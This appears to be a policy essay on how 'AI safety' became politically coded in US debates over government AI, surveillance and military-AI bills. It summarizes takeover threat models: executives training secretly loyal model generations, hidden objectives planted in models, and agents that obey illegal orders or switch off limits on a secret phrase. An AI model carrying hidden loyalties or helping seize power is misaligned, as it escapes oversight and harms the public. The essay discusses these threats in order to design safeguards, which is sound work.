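The clearest documented effects are on access to agencies. In 2024 Cruz attacked GovAI partly for helping shape NIST's guidance on dangerous models, and in 2026 the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from the testing office partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Companies now risk losing access too. In his June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may have the ability to block the use of a system the military depends on. A company that trains its model to refuse to profile protesters might therefore lose defense work. That is conjecture so far, and the cause would be a dispute over control rather than the word "safety."

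Grants carry a different risk. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, served on a House subcommittee that investigated the National Science Foundation (NSF). Her *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026) describes multimillion-dollar NSF grants for AI tools to censor online speech "at scale" and repeats the subcommittee's claim that NSF tried for years to hide its role. NIST dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers in March 2025, so applicants have a reason to choose other words. We can only guess whether many now do, or whether the word "safety" alone has cost anyone a grant. Hageman's complaint about hiding suggests that rewording may also be risky. If a scientist continues the same study of misinformation under a new title, an investigator who finds the old title may treat the change as proof of bad faith.

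The association may also affect who joins a coalition. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills on military AI from the first half of 2026. Democrats alone introduced five of them. The sixth, from Democrat Mark Kelly of Arizona and Republican Tom Cotton of Arkansas, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the people who use it.

The parties are less divided than a list of sponsors suggests, though. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that in June the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted text that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had written for the annual defense bill. Republicans who had not sponsored limits on military AI were willing to include them in a bill they controlled.

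Evidence is scarcest on whether Republicans hear a warning about AI and tyranny as an attack on Trump. Some warnings could easily be read that way. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) borrows Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a president who orders commandos to assassinate a rival, which comes from her dissent in *Trump v. United States*, a case about Trump's own immunity from prosecution. The paper's other example is an AI system at the tax agency that picks the president's opponents for audits. A Republican can easily imagine a Democratic president wanting such a system.

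Politicians also tie the issue to other disputes. In *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026), Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin took credit for the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI, but said she had voted against the bill containing them because it did nothing about "President Trump's war in Iran."

### What each side is afraid of

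Writers on the left and the right both describe officials misusing AI, but they expect different officials to do it.

| | On the right | On the left |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | The government uses AI, or pressure on AI companies, to suppress opinions | The government uses AI to watch people and to replace officials who might refuse an order |
| Who would do it | Science agencies, regulators and large technology companies | The president, the military and the police |
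| Typical example | NSF grants for tools that find and restrict speech | A military that uses AI to spy on Americans |
| Preferred remedy | Let citizens sue the officials responsible | Ban some uses and require human authorization for others |

The two accounts overlap most on monitoring. Software that scans millions of posts for opinions to remove can also find people to investigate. A civil libertarian who objects only to the investigations, or a conservative who objects only to the removals, is relying on officials not to use the software for both.

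The left's fear of politically loyal security forces has less of a counterpart on the right. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a detailed account of it, although the danger it describes does not depend on party and company executives are among the suspects. Forethought describes three ways around a dictator's need for human cooperation:

1. A head of state replaces people with AI systems that obey him alone.
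2. The head of an AI company has its systems train the next generation to be secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the military deploys one of them.
3. A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack into the weapons of others.

All three depend on AI that is far more capable than anything available in April 2025, when Forethought published the report.

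### Safeguards that answer both

Hageman has introduced a bill that would let people sue federal employees who use AI to violate their right to free speech. The bill addresses a problem that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also raise, that legal immunities protect the government from many lawsuits even when it breaks the law. They point out another problem that a right to sue would not solve. An AI system could select taxpayers for audits based on their party without leaving a record of anyone deciding to do so, and a taxpayer can't prove discrimination without evidence.

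A log of what the system was told to do and how it chose its targets would supply that evidence. The Senate defense bill would require such logs for weapons, and Congress could also require them for software that searches posts or selects people for audits. Congress could also extend Hageman's proposed right to sue over censorship to cover surveillance, which would give each side a remedy against the other's officials.

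Buying from several AI developers would also help with both sets of fears. Forethought recommends it so that one company's secretly loyal model can't control the whole military. In his June memorandum, Trump also told agencies to do this and to make sure that no company could materially modify a system without the government's knowledge, which is a sensible protection against a disloyal executive. But the same sentence forbids companies from blocking a use, which removes a check on the government.

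Testing models before release is much harder to agree on. Forethought wants developers to tell government testers what their models can do, while Hageman treats government inspection of new models as part of the censorship she opposes. One possible compromise is a law that limits the tests to security and, as Forethought also recommends, lets members of Congress from all major parties see the results. A Republican who suspects the testers of judging a model's politics could then check the results.

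### Whose agreement Forethought's proposals need

Forethought addresses its main proposals to AI developers, governments and independent groups. The table sorts these proposals by who would have to agree to them. The row on states is an inference, because the main recommendations do not mention states separately.

| Who must agree | Main proposals | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Train models to obey the law, check them for secret loyalties, and restrict even senior executives' access | Competitors may not do the same |
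| The executive | Divide control of military AI among several officials, buy from several developers, and keep government AI out of party politics | The president would be limiting his own power |
| Congress | Make the companies' measures compulsory and build up its own technical staff | A president can veto the bill |
| States | Protect whistleblowers, require audits, and set terms for AI that state police use | Federal law may override state rules |

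Companies could start soonest, since a developer can change how it trains its own models without anyone's permission, but outsiders would find it hard to check the result. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and asked teams to find it. The teams that could see the training data succeeded, and a team that could only query the finished model did not. An auditor therefore needs access to training data, which companies rarely give.

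Forethought also hoped contracts would be hard to undo, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. A limit in one company's contract protects the public only if the other capable suppliers insist on it too.

The proposals that matter most for preventing a coup need the agreement of the executive branch, which they would restrain. Forethought answers with a "veil of ignorance" argument that everyone, including today's leaders, has a reason to want protection because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. The argument is weak when put to a sitting president, who knows who is in power. It is better suited to members of Congress, since a Republican senator who votes on such a rule in 2027 does not know which party will control the executive branch in 2029.

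Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that they would still help because some people would seize power only if given an easy opportunity. That seems right, and it is a reason to adopt modest rules early rather than wait for ones that nobody could repeal.

### One rule in three wordings

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that AI agents doing the government's most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, must refuse to break the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman." A soldier has a duty to refuse an illegal order and may face prosecution for obeying it. An AI system can't go to prison, so its developer has to train it to refuse. O'Keefe et al. (2025) make the argument at length in a law review article. The proposal would work roughly like this:

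1. Congress gives AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. At present the law binds people, and an AI system is not a person.
2. Congress lists the laws that an agent must obey, beginning with core parts of constitutional and criminal law.
3. Developers train their agents to refuse orders that would break those laws.
4. An agency that wants to use federal money for an agent must first show, by a test that Congress specifies, that the agent refuses.

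The last two steps depend on AI safety research, whatever politicians call it. Testers would need to know whether an agent still obeys the law when nobody seems to be watching, and whether a secret phrase can switch the limit off. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 suggest that developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will obey the law.

A senator could write the same basic rule in three ways:

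- In safety terms: "Before an agency uses an AI agent to investigate or detain people, independent testers must confirm that it is safe, meaning that it refuses illegal orders."
- In civil liberties terms: "No agency may use an AI agent that will obey an order to search Americans without a warrant, suppress lawful speech, or select people for audits by party."
- In national security terms: "An AI agent in military or intelligence service must obey lawful orders from the constitutional chain of command, and no supplier, foreign power or rogue officer may be able to change that."

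The safety version has Democratic precedents. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York promoted her own military AI bill by warning of consequences that "make all of us less safe," according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). In October 2026 the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, also put safety first in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Cruz would probably object to the testers, as he did to the AI Safety Institute, and Hageman probably would too if the testers worked for the government. Neither would have to defend illegal orders, because the word "safe" would let them argue instead about who decides what is safe.

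The aim of the civil liberties version is harder for Republicans to oppose, because Trump endorsed most of it in his June memorandum. The objection would come from the Pentagon, which rejected Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance because a company had imposed it. A ban imposed by Congress would address that complaint, but perhaps not the Pentagon's underlying wish for freedom of action. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the Senate's draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Liang found the draft's protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills. If Republicans or the Pentagon insisted on the vaguer text, they resisted most on surveillance, but the committee may have had other reasons for it.

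The national security version has the best record with Republicans. The Senate committee's text would require autonomous weapons and military AI to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and would let human operators intervene or shut a system down. It would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In June, Liang described the House committee's version as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon, so the Senate's limits may not survive.

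Civil libertarians would object that this version covers too little. It would not apply to the tax agency, and "lawful" is a low standard in national security. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues, for example, that it would not be clearly illegal to place drones in every country with orders to attack that country's leader under certain conditions. Gillibrand's bill would not restrict non-lethal systems or those for "so-called defensive purposes," and some advocates told Responsible Statecraft that such workarounds could make the Democratic bills ineffective.

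The committee also relies heavily on human judgment, which may be a weak check when decisions are made quickly. Just Security reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers working at that rate have little time to question an order, so an agent that refused clearly illegal orders would be a useful second check.

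All three versions face an objection that better wording would not resolve. A rule about unlawful orders requires someone to decide which orders are unlawful, and the president claims authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the president's lawyers decide, an agent may stop a rogue officer but will obey a president whose lawyers have approved the order. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress can constitutionally impose the rule, though they want a stronger argument to present to courts that favor executive power. The safest course is probably to start with orders that courts have already held illegal.

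### Avoiding the word

The simplest response to political coding is to stop saying "AI safety" and describe the work in words that both parties accept. This has produced some results. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system about as capable as a person at most mental work. LawAI calls the annual defense act one of Congress's most powerful tools for AI policy, and says Congress uses it quietly. Cotton's support for the bill with Kelly fits this pattern. In *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, published by Senator Kelly's office, Cotton argued that soldiers need training to stay ready "when AI systems fail," and many safety researchers would agree.

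Trump's June memorandum adds to this vocabulary by requiring AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and it directs agencies to prioritize research on these qualities. A scientist who studies hidden loyalties could apply for that funding with little change to the project. But the memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behavior toward a given set of objectives, and it does not specify whose. A would-be dictator needs an army of robots that is perfectly steerable in this sense. If people working against authoritarian uses of AI adopt the government's words, they have to keep adding that control must be lawful.

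Substitute words can also become politically coded. "Guardrails" already appears in Slotkin's bill, the progressive think tank's headline and EPIC's criticism of Trump's memorandum. New words also don't automatically attract new partners. Slotkin defended her bill as common sense and tied it to the need to "win the AI race against China," according to her office, but no Republican joined her in introducing it.

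There seem to be no experiments testing whether wording changes how Republicans and Democrats respond to the same warning about AI. The closest research concerns content moderation. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States, predicted that Republicans would accept moderation in the name of safety more readily than moderation to reduce bias, because safety fits conservative ideas about security and protection. This hypothesis is about chatbots and images rather than coups, but it is consistent with polls in which most Republicans want AI safety rules. It suggests that the word "safety" may put off Republican officials more than Republican voters.

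Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing people one of the three drafts above, chosen at random, with half the copies attributed to a Democratic senator and half to a Republican. With about 400 Republicans per wording, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. If the senator's party mattered more than the wording, advocates would do better to spend their time finding Republican sponsors than rewording their drafts.

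### Recruiting on the right

Conservatives have their own reasons to support much of this work. Hageman wants to protect people from officials who use AI against them. The libertarian Cato Institute and a taxpayers' group supported Anthropic in court, and Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. None of them had to accept the Biden administration's definition of safety to do so. A warning about government AI is also harder to dismiss as an attack on Republicans when it comes from a conservative sponsor such as Hageman.

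Recruiting on the right would require involving conservatives before a proposal is finished. Hageman is likely to ask for strict limits on government testing. Some people on the right would want an assurance that rules against misuse won't be used to restrict opinions. Advocates who have treated censorship complaints as a distraction would have to address some of them in their work, and might lose progressive allies as a result. Some effective altruists have recommended neither allying with AI bias researchers nor openly opposing them. That position is probably too distant for anti-authoritarian work, which needs civil rights lawyers who understand surveillance.

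The advocates' connections are another difficulty. Two of the people behind Forethought's report did most of the research while they worked at Open Philanthropy. The report does not represent that organization's views, but a senator who shares Cruz's suspicion of this network may not read far enough to learn this. That senator might be more receptive to the tax audit example if it came from a conservative legal group.

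There is good evidence that such coalitions can block measures such as the moratorium, but much less that they can pass new limits on government. Republican support for the Pentagon study or for general language on human judgment is not yet support for a ban on surveillance. Recruiting conservative sponsors is still the response best suited to this work, mainly because their support gives some assurance that a rule will outlast a change of president.

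### Letting one party carry the issue

People in the effective altruism movement have argued online over how bad it would be for one party to adopt AI safety. The pessimists fear that the other party could come to oppose all AI safety measures, and they point to gun control as a precedent. Gun control was mostly a technical question of preventing crime until 1977, when activists took over the National Rifle Association's annual meeting and turned the group toward defending the right to bear arms. Gun laws then became more extreme in both directions. Still, voters in both parties support keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

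Others reply that partisan movements pass laws. A bipartisan idea can fail even if it offends nobody, whereas a party that adopts an issue supplies staff, money and votes. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without a single Republican vote, and it survived Republican attempts at repeal. Even a party in the minority can win small administrative changes or continue its work through private charity. A third group thinks any issue becomes partisan once enough voters care about it, whatever its advocates do, so advocates should pass quiet bipartisan bills while they can.

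The third group's advice fits the defense bills well but is probably too late for AI as a whole, which was already a subject of the 2026 campaign. The argument for a partisan strategy is also stronger since Democrats won the House in November. From January 2027 they can hold hearings on government surveillance without asking Republicans. They can also refuse to pass a spending bill without a condition like the one O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose, which would bar federal money for AI agents that obey illegal orders. The Senate and the president would still have to agree to the condition, but they also need a spending bill to pass.

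The health care law is an imperfect model because it soon gave millions of people insurance they did not want to lose. A ban on AI-assisted political surveillance protects people who may never know they were at risk, so it would have fewer defenders when the other party came to power. Democrats could also lose interest once a president of their own party controlled the surveillance. If Democrats do use a spending bill, they would do better to choose conditions that Republicans will want under a Democratic president, such as a ban on choosing whom to audit for taxes by party.
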